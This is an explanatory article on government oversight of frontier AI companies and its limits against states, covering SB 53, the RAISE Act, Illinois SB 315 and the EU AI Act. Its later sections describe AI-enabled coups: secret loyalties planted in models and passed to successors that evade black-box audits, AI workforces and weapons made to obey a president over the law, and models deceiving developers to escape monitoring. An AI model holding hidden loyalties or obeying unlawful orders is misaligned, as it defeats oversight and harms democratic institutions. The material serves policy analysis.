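# Government oversight of frontier AI development and its limits against states

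## What regulators can see, and who counts as a state actor

Government oversight of frontier AI development is a recent effort by public authorities to find out what the leading AI companies are building and how they use it, and to restrain them where the work looks dangerous. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Whether the European Union's AI Act covers the same use is still an open question. The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, US states have moved ahead without one while federal policymakers argue over whether to let them.

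Rules of this kind are aimed at companies, which are convenient to regulate because a government can demand their records, fine them and order them to stop. Governments have no comparable authority above them. If officials misuse AI, the inspectors work for the same state, often for the same branch of it. A foreign government does not answer to the company's regulator or its courts. Rules that would restrain OpenAI or Anthropic quite well may therefore do very little to restrain a defence ministry, at home or abroad.

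### Seeing a developer and stopping one

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Legislators need something they can measure, so they tend to use the amount of computation used in training, though it is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate in 2026, covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, uses the same computing threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

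Much of what a regulator would want to know about happens before there is a product to inspect. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Pistillo records that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. The public could not examine the model during those months.

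A developer may also keep a model internal permanently, or almost permanently. Anthropic gave its own staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It published the model's *System Card* (2026) on 7 April, then gave access to a small number of partners and withheld general release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a developer whose model speeds up its own research has a commercial reason not to sell that model to competitors. Governments generally cannot see this internal use, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

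Visibility means what a government body can learn about a developer's models, internal use, security and incidents, whether or not it can act on what it learns. Oversight is visibility plus the power to demand changes, impose penalties or stop an activity. A government can have visibility without oversight. In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, told the Commerce Department to require developers to report on their training runs, their security and the results of their safety tests. The order apparently rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which is a power to collect information. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of the powers that US agencies already hold, concludes that a full system of licences for building and releasing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

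The US government has shown that it can stop a company quickly. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. US export rules can treat showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which helps explain why the ban covered people in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. It announced the shutdown that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

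Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow method for getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The company is not a neutral source on this. It did not dispute the power itself, and wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. If its account is right, officials had a strong power to stop the company but rather limited visibility into the risk, or at least would not share what they could see.

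Public transparency is disclosure that anyone can read, unlike a confidential report to officials. It includes system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, and regulators' published findings. A regulator can stop publishing its findings without losing any information itself. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI), has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular systems had stopped appearing.

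### Decisive capability

The gravest fears about AI in the hands of a company or a state concern a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages great enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because the holder may have to be secure against future attacks as well as present ones.

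The American monopoly on atomic weapons after 1945 is the favourite historical example, but a disputed one. In the *Superintelligence 7* reading-group discussion (KatjaGrace, 2014), one participant suggested that the United States could have struck Soviet cities with its few bombs and built more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled a country that had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace added, more relevantly to oversight, that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside it would have found that hard.

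Bostrom's definition does not distinguish between an advantage over other countries and an advantage over one's own citizens and institutions, and that distinction is essential for thinking about states. The first requires overcoming foreign armies, economies and AI programmes, while the second requires overcoming courts, a legislature, a press, and the soldiers and officials who must carry out orders. The atomic bomb gave President Truman enormous leverage abroad but no means of ruling without Congress. AI might work differently because it could do the jobs of the people whose refusal restrains a ruler, which is the worry behind research on AI-enabled coups. A middling power could conceivably use AI to tighten its control at home while remaining weak abroad.

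Decisive capability is AI capability that would let its holder override either its rivals or the domestic institutions that normally restrain it. This is a lower bar than Bostrom's, because a holder can meet it without ruling the world.

Researchers disagree about whether AI will yield either advantage. Stix and colleagues think that a company using AI to automate its own research could rapidly increase its AI capabilities in secret, gather power undetected and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was more doubtful in the 2014 discussion. He noted that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times more productive, it would command roughly a trillion dollars' worth of output and still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize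 the world's resources without serious repercussions. He made an exception for the case where AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the economy, which could take a company from 0.01 per cent of the world's resources to 90 per cent. He judged such a jump not too likely, and saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without one.

Christiano's calculations are twelve years old and fit a company better than a state. A large government starts with one of those militaries rather than a billion dollars, so it needs to grow by a far smaller multiple to overtake the rest. He also expected confiscation to hold back a rich firm, but a government doesn't face the same constraint, because governments are the ones that confiscate firms' assets.

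Human caution may still provide some restraint. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's argument that many of the factors that keep people from exploiting a decisive advantage would not apply to an artificial system. One such factor is people's wariness of staking everything they have on an even chance. In a state that holds advanced AI, people are still in charge, and their wariness remains a restraint as long as they make the decisions. Regulators do not supply this restraint and cannot rely on it.

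### Three ways for a state to hold advanced AI

The home state is the government under whose law a developer operates, including its military and intelligence services. It might buy a model under contract and misuse it, demand priority access, or take over the developer. Some of the laws that support oversight also contain powers the state could use for these purposes. The Defense Production Act, which supported the 2023 reporting duty, also allows the president to make companies put certain government contracts ahead of other customers. Commentators have suggested using that power to secure cloud computing in a crisis. LawAI considers the most aggressive uses of the Act unlikely because recent administrations have used it cautiously.

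The line between company and state can also shift. Stix and colleagues say that developers may merge with future government projects or undergo a soft form of nationalisation, and they expect many of the dangers of internal deployment to remain if that happens. Only people inside the government could then examine a model that had previously been closed to everyone outside the company.

The home state largely inspects itself. CAISI is part of the executive branch, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reported, citing two former officials. Critics fear that politics will influence its findings, while others expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, but neither outcome would make it an independent inspector of the White House.

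Other parts of the state can act as a counterweight, meaning a person, institution or technical arrangement that can refuse, delay, expose or reverse a use of power. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, lawmakers promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties with the industry (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), though these are only promises so far.

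A foreign state is any government outside the regulator's jurisdiction, and it may build advanced AI of its own. US and EU regulators cannot enforce a subpoena against a laboratory that such a government runs on its own soil. Other countries can still restrict what the laboratory buys. The United States requires licences for exports of advanced chips to China, with the stated aim of limiting China's ability to develop AI for purposes contrary to US security. Such controls can make a programme slower and more expensive, but they do not let anyone inspect it.

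A foreign state may instead steal a model that a company has built. AI Frontiers argues that a finished model could be worth more to a thief than the means of making one, because by 2025 a frontier training run cost close to $1 billion and needed chips that export controls aim to keep from US adversaries. The thief would want the company's internal version, which is months ahead of anything on sale. RAND, a US research institute, grades the security of AI developers from level 1, enough to deter hobbyists, to level 5, enough to withstand the most capable attackers in the world. Google described the security of its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2.

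A regulator can help prevent theft by demanding better security from a domestic company, but it has to do so before a model is stolen. The June directive worked because customers reached Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through systems that Anthropic controlled. Anthropic would have no such control over a stolen copy running in another country's data centre.

The table sets the company beside the three state cases.

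| Who holds the AI | Who can see | Who can punish | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Its home government, where law or agreement gives access; outside assessors whom the company admits | Regulators and courts | The home government, by order |
| The home state, using or taking over a domestic model | Its own inspectors, legislature and courts, so far as the executive discloses; insiders | Courts and legislature, usually afterwards; voters | Courts and legislature, if the executive obeys; staff and suppliers, if they refuse |
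| A foreign state, building its own | Its own institutions; other countries' intelligence services; inspectors, if a treaty admits them | Other governments, through sanctions | Its own institutions; outsiders can slow it by withholding chips, or try force |
| A foreign state, stealing a model | The developer and its home government, if they detect the theft; little of the later use | The home government, through sanctions or prosecution of anyone within reach | The developer and its home government, before the theft; no outside regulator afterwards |

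### Four views on who should see and hold advanced AI

Supporters of government visibility want officials to know what developers build and use internally, so that no company can acquire dangerous capability unobserved. Others think governments are the greater danger because they already command force, and want to keep any state from gaining exclusive control of the most capable systems. Advocates of a government-led project want the state to build or direct those systems itself, because they think private companies should not hold such power. Another group wants to inform the public as well as the regulator, so that people outside government can object when officials do nothing or are themselves the problem.

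## The case for government visibility into AI companies

Supporters of government visibility argue mainly from timing. A government can stop a company from training a dangerous model, but once the model exists there may be no reliable way to get rid of it. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes this argument in detail in *The Closing Window* (2026). He asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decided to.

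His answer depends largely on the difference between training a model and running one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide. The finished model can run on a few chips. Its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, are easy to copy. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines, so a developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove it had deleted every copy.

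Officials therefore need to know about a model before it is finished, and preferably before training starts. Barnett wants governments to require companies to report model capabilities, safety incidents and chip stocks, and to protect whistleblowers. He also suggests outside audits, interviews with staff and resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He is especially concerned about models that can automate AI research, because a company could use one to build more dangerous successors.

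Visibility is only one of Barnett's five recommendations, and he does not claim it would be enough. The others are to track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, and pursue diplomacy. He admits that current tests often miss important capabilities and that nobody can yet identify the point of no return, so a regulator could receive every report on his list and still not know whether to act. He replies that governments should act early because clear warning may never come, but this supports precaution more than it supports reporting.

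OpenAI, which such rules would bind, agrees that officials see too little. Its proposal for a US federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), focuses especially on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI says policymakers have limited visibility into progress towards it and no reliable way to measure it. The company argues that elected governments, rather than any one laboratory, should decide how fast AI advances, and that they need good information to do so. OpenAI has commercial reasons to want a single federal law, but it had little to gain by exaggerating how poorly officials understand its work.

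### From a report to a change of behaviour

Suppose a developer has publicly promised to test whether a new model can evade its controls before using the model widely inside the company. Officials then learn from a report or an inspection that staff have used the model for two months without the test. They can warn the company, fine it, restrict its use of the model, or alert other agencies and developers with similar systems. A company that expects this will run the test first, so officials may never need to use their powers.

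Officials can make this comparison only if the company has promised something specific. A developer that promises to take "appropriate measures" has given them very little to check. The company must also expect to lose more from a violation than it gains.

Economists write that last condition as p(F + L) > G, where p is the chance that officials detect the violation, F is the fine, L is everything else the company loses if caught, and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. L might include cancelled contracts, departing staff or an order to withdraw a product. The formula makes the useful simplification that a company weighs average costs and benefits in money.

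Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion and a one-in-ten chance of being detected (p = 0.1), leaving out the other losses for now. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the expected fine is 0.1 × $1 million, or $100,000, which the company takes in in under three minutes. If the maximum is 3 per cent of turnover, the fine could reach $600 million, and the expected fine is $60 million.

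Suppose that skipping some safety tests would bring a model to market earlier and earn the company an extra $50 million. Only the larger fine would deter it. Better detection alone would not make the $1 million fine a deterrent, because a company certain to be caught would still come out $49 million ahead. If p is 0.1, the other losses would have to exceed $499 million for a $1 million fine to be enough.

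An order that stopped all of this company's sales for ten days would cost it about $550 million in revenue. The US government's June 2026 directive against Anthropic showed that officials can withdraw models from sale in a single evening. A company might reasonably fear such an order much more than any fine under a state transparency law, although different officials would have to issue it.

The calculation changes when the actor can set its own F. A government decides whether to prosecute its own officials, and a fine that one department pays to another leaves the government no poorer. If it sets F at zero, the condition becomes pL > G. At p = 0.1, the other losses must be more than ten times the gain, and they must come from people the government does not control, such as voters, independent judges and officials who refuse to cooperate. The government can also lower p by keeping the programme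 secret. Multiplying the statutory fine by 600, as in the company example, would give a government that never charged itself no more reason to comply.

This reasoning also fails for some companies. A developer that believes it is close to an enormous commercial or strategic prize may put G higher than any fine it could pay. Officials then need the power to stop it and enough information to use that power before the harm occurs.

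### What the four laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with much the same structure, and the European Union has its AI Act. The table compares their main terms.

| Law | Whom it covers | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who receives the reports | Penalties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent dangers, an appropriate authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
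| New York, RAISE Act | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent dangers, an appropriate authority | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | State emergency management agency and attorney general | Civil penalties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
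| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for the most capable, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with a transition until August 2027 for older models |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction,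 carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The company largely chooses its own standard, and the state can penalise it for falling short. *California SB 53* (2025), as archived online by AGORA, also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, but not when they keep it inside the company. For internal use, they send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

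California's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. By then, a warning would come too late for officials to keep the thief from using the model. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

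New York's law keeps the same definitions but sets shorter deadlines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. Large developers must also file a statement of their owners and contacts every two years and pay a share of the new office's costs. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the office write further reporting rules and requires developers to get its agreement if they want a different schedule for their internal-use summaries.

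Two of the supporters' favourite tools are third-party audits and whistleblower protections. Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act contained both, but the final law contains neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). California does protect employees who are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

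Illinois went further on audits with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The state House had passed it by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), so support for this kind of visibility is not confined to one party.

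An audit raises p in the formula, the chance of detection, which helps most when F or L is large. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 adds $400,000 to the expected value of a $1 million fine, but $240 million to that of a $600 million fine.

Illinois also requires large developers to send officials regular summaries of the risks from internal use and to report critical incidents to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The state disclosure statement and whistleblower duties take effect in January 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

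The EU can impose the largest fine and has the clearest power to stop a model. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require a provider to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines.

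The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet these duties. Its signatories agree to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model. They also agree to report incidents within set times, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in another way.

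Much of this information never reaches the public. California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, and Illinois exempts specified information from its own. EU officials must also protect trade secrets. In California and New York, companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The states will publish annual reports that combine incidents and omit names. A state office that cannot stop a dangerous model may still be able to warn an agency that can, because California officials may pass incident reports to the federal government and New York's office may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other agencies.

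None of the four laws is mainly a restraint on governments. New York's law, for instance, covers only nongovernmental developers, and the EU's excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

### What the federal government could add

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the apparent basis for President Biden's 2023 reporting order, lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". According to LawAI, the Commerce Department has mostly used this power for one-off surveys of defence-related industries, and its last survey of the AI industry was in 1994. The continuous reporting Biden ordered was unusual. LawAI considers the public arguments against the order's legality doubtful, but sees a risk of executive overreach. The version of the Act that LawAI examined was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

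Other parts of the Act could help officials use what they learn. Section 703 allows agencies to hire experts outside the normal civil service and pay them more. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. LawAI suggests that developers could use such an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, or to pause or pace their largest training runs. Export controls can restrict models more forcefully, but they generally do not cover software that a company has already published.

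OpenAI's blueprint would make the federal role permanent. Congress would adopt the core requirements that the three state laws share, then bar states from regulating the same risks. Companies would have to test for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, undergo annual audits, secure their unreleased models and report incidents, including unauthorised access to sensitive model weights. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release. Certified assessors would also examine large developers periodically, because OpenAI accepts that tests at release may reveal too little about internal use.

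CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block it. If the centre missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a response to the blueprint of the same title, reviews these proposals provision by provision. Fatima Faisal Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, separates a "detection layer" of audits and disclosure from a "consequence layer" that determines what happens to a company that breaks the rules. OpenAI specifies the detection layer much more fully. It says companies should remain liable for severe harms but does not say who could sue or what standard of care would apply. In the deterrence condition, OpenAI proposes ways to raise p but leaves F and much of L to Congress.

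Khan's criticism of automatically allowing release after a missed deadline is hard to answer. CAISI would have the least influence when it was busiest, because a backlog would make it miss more deadlines. She suggests a time-limited extension instead, or funding that keeps pace with the number of evaluations. A House draft bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she expects the main difficulty to be paying for experts whom the companies also want to hire.

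She also warns that if Congress cancels the state laws before CAISI has working methods and enough staff, companies could face neither the old rules nor an effective replacement. Settling definitions alone could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

Some of Khan's proposed fixes are straightforward. Companies could file unredacted reports confidentially, so that a regulator could check what the public versions leave out. The government could also assess the models itself, since by her count the United States has only about five frontier developers. Certified private assessors make sense when there are too many companies for officials to handle.

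Khan grants that withholding a veto from CAISI, as OpenAI proposes, serves a legitimate liberal value by preventing a single government censor from standing between a company and the public. She thinks disclosure and later liability could work well enough for most risks, but they could not for a catastrophe, because a court cannot undo the event. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stricter federal scheme, with testing modelled on aviation and a government power to block or reverse releases that fail. Anthropic's approach fits the supporters' argument better for the gravest risks, because if officials need early information on the grounds that some mistakes are irreversible, they should also be able to stop a release when that information shows a serious enough danger.

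### Burdens on companies and advantages for incumbents

Critics object that large companies can more easily afford the lawyers and safety staff needed for reports, audits and evaluations than smaller rivals can. A rule meant to restrain OpenAI could therefore protect it from competition. OpenAI's support for federal regulation makes this more plausible, but a rule can still be good even if a company supports it out of self-interest.

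Legislators have responded mainly by limiting who has to comply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York does not count companies as frontier developers if they only use, host or build products on other developers' models, so a hospital that buys an AI system or a start-up that builds an app on one has no duties as a frontier developer. California's legislature states in SB 53 that it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than the one Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

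Even a company that trains a frontier model has fairly simple duties if its revenue is below $500 million. In California and New York, it must report critical incidents and publish basic facts when it releases a model, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. It does not have to write a safety framework or send quarterly summaries of internal use. The civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers. For companies with the full duties, the paperwork probably costs little compared with training.

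This answers most of the objection to the existing laws, but less of the objection to what may come next. Khan describes audits and pre-release evaluations as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to enter the frontier tier. Whether they would be a significant barrier depends on who pays for them and where Congress sets the threshold, and OpenAI's blueprint settles neither point.

Fixed thresholds also become less accurate over time. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10²⁶ operations, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 0.7 × 10²⁶ a year from now, so the American laws would not cover its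 developer. California has partly anticipated this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The legislature also acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future.

Incumbents may gain a more lasting advantage by influencing the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with frontier developers, using data the developers supply. Officials need that expertise, but whoever designs the measure also influences which company appears dangerous. A generous exemption for small firms would not reduce this influence. Khan recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final decision on their content.

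## The case that governments are the greater danger

Laws such as California's SB 53 have officials oversee AI companies, but some writers think governments deserve at least as much suspicion as companies do, because a government already has most of what anyone would need to rule by force. A company that wanted to take over a country would first have to gain control of soldiers, police, courts and a tax system, or find a way around them, whereas a head of state starts with all of these. The people who run these institutions are the main restraint on a head of state, since soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign or talk to reporters, and workers can strike.

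Advanced AI could end rulers' dependence on other people to keep power by doing those people's jobs. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make this argument in the most detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought. "Today, even dictators rely on others to maintain their power," they write. Their argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers.

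Refusing an order can matter even when someone else carries it out. For example, in the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and a third official carried out the order. The refusals delayed the dismissal by only an evening, but they showed the country what Nixon was trying to do, and he resigned the following August. If obedient software had staffed the department, there would have been no resignations for newspapers to report.

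Replacing many officials with copies of one AI model also removes the variety among them, so the model could provide much less protection against unlawful orders even if it were as scrupulous as the average official. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that systems built on humans are less likely to fail all at once. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of ten officials, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Ten copies of a model with the same 30 per cent chance of refusing would probably all make the same decision, so the chance that all ten comply would be about 70 per cent.

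Real officials and soldiers are not independent either, because they watch what their colleagues do. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), which is about the report, Tom Davidson used Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why this helps plotters. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they join whichever side they expect to win, and a plotter's main task is to convince them that the outcome is already decided. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Davidson therefore thinks a plotter would not need a fully automated army. It might be enough for 10 per cent of the army's AI systems to be loyal to the plotter if the other 90 per cent stayed out of any constitutional crisis.

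Mature democracies almost never suffer military coups, but they are more vulnerable to executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on the office one at a time, for instance by packing the courts. Davidson's clearest example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and he considers Hungary a more recent one. The leaders of both countries did this without AI, but they needed many people who were willing to help.

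### Loyalty, secrecy and access

Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors, and presidents and chief executives would benefit from them in different ways.

An AI workforce is "singularly loyal" if it obeys one person or a small group ahead of the law or the institution it works for. A head of state can ask for this openly. Presidents often formally command their armed forces, and Davidson told AXRP that under current law it might be completely legal to program military robots to follow the commander-in-chief's instructions. In one of the report's scenarios, a government buys such robots during a confrontation with a rival power and has them trained to follow both the law and the president, but nobody specifies which comes first. As a result, the robots sometimes obey illegal orders.

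Such a mistake would not require bad intentions. Generals may be reluctant to let a machine decide whether an order is lawful, and in a constitutional crisis the courts, the legislature and the president may disagree about what the law requires. A plotter with better AI advisers than anyone else could also search for legal arguments that the military systems would accept but a human officer would dismiss as absurd.

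A chief executive can probably get an obedient workforce more easily than a president can, because companies have wide freedom in how they organise their own work. But the executive still has to get control of an army. According to the report, this could be done through a "secret loyalty", in which a model appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. An executive could order the company's internal AI systems to build this loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on until the armed forces bought equipment that one of them controlled. A president has less need for secret loyalties because he or she can usually give orders openly. They become more useful to officials if the government controls an AI project so closely that the officials are effectively its executives. A foreign state might also try to create a secret loyalty through an insider.

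In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Researchers have since built test models with narrow hidden loyalties, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that audits without access to a model's internals can miss them. The coup report had already cited an experiment in which a team without such access missed a hidden objective that teams with the training data found. A regulator that can only question a finished model may therefore learn very little about any hidden loyalties it has.

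Exclusive access lets a few people use capabilities that nobody else has. The report roughly estimates how much labor this could provide. By 2030 the largest AI company may have about 10²³ operations per second of computing power, and estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Assuming AI becomes as efficient as the brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers, depending on which brain estimate is used. An AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while an average American works about 1,800, so even one million copies would do the work of nearly five million people, more than twice the civilian workforce of the US federal government.

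The owner of such a workforce would gain most if rivals had nothing similar. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will produce three years' worth of progress in four months. A company four months ahead could then have an advantage like ChatGPT's over GPT-2. Its chief executive would see the new models first and could demand unmonitored use of them, citing productivity. A head of state would have to get them from the company, but could demand them by citing national security, and employees would find it hard to object. A government could also extend the lead to many years by merging the leading companies into one project.

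None of this shows that governments are the greater danger. The report names AI company leaders, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and company leaders as the most likely source of secret loyalties. The case for worrying more about governments is that a president has fewer steps to complete than a company executive, and can take most of them openly and perhaps legally. Other people, including the government, also have an interest in stopping an executive.

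### A president with an obedient workforce

In a hypothetical country, the president replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that take instructions only from her. The country has a well-equipped regulator of AI companies, which receives regular reports on internal use, hires auditors and can demand documents. These powers are broader than those provided by any of the US state laws.

The president begins by promising cheaper government and signs a contract to put a leading developer's model in every department. The regulator can read the developer's safety framework and terms of service, and it sees that the company has gained a large customer. If the company has publicly promised to limit what governments may do with its models, the regulator might be able to enforce that promise. Otherwise the regulator has no grounds to intervene, and many governments will sign such contracts for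 good reasons.

The White House then asks for a special version that puts presidential directives first and only minimally checks whether they are legal. The company has to retrain the model on its own premises, so an auditor with access to the training instructions could see exactly what has changed. This is the regulator's best chance to detect the change, but it may still be unable to act, because a model that obeys the president does not obviously break any rule. California's law, for example, is aimed at catastrophic incidents. The regulator could warn the legislature if the law allows it to share what it knows and its director does not work for the president.

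Departments begin to replace their staff with AI. Some officials resign in protest, but the president was going to dismiss them anyway. The model decides which tax returns to examine and which companies to prosecute. Governments often have legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let the president use all of them against her opponents. Each prosecution might be lawful on its own. The regulator can see that the developer is selling the government more computing time, but it has no authority over the tax office and cannot read its files. Journalists and defence lawyers are more likely than the regulator to notice the pattern.

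During a confrontation abroad, the defence ministry buys autonomous weapons built on the same model and connects them directly to the president's office. The contracts are secret. The regulator may know that the company has supplied a military version, but it does not know whose orders the weapons will follow. Laws such as the EU's AI Act also exclude purely military systems.

Finally, the legislature votes to remove the president, and she orders the weapons to surround the legislature building. The remaining human units hear that the rest of the army supports her, and they stay in barracks. The regulator finds out from the news. It could order the developer to withdraw the model, but this would work only if the model still ran on the company's computers and the company dared to switch it off.

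The regulator knew most while the company was retraining the model, long before anyone was in physical danger, and almost nothing once the weapons were in place. A rule about what developers may build for governments could have helped if it had been in force before the president made her request, but more frequent incident reports would have made no difference.

Automation also weakens the deterrent that remains when a government sets its own fine at zero. With fewer human staff, there are fewer people who might expose the plan, which lowers p, the chance of detection. Automation also lowers L, the losses other than the fine, because the president no longer risks losing the cooperation of the officials it has replaced.

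### Why the same authors want more government oversight

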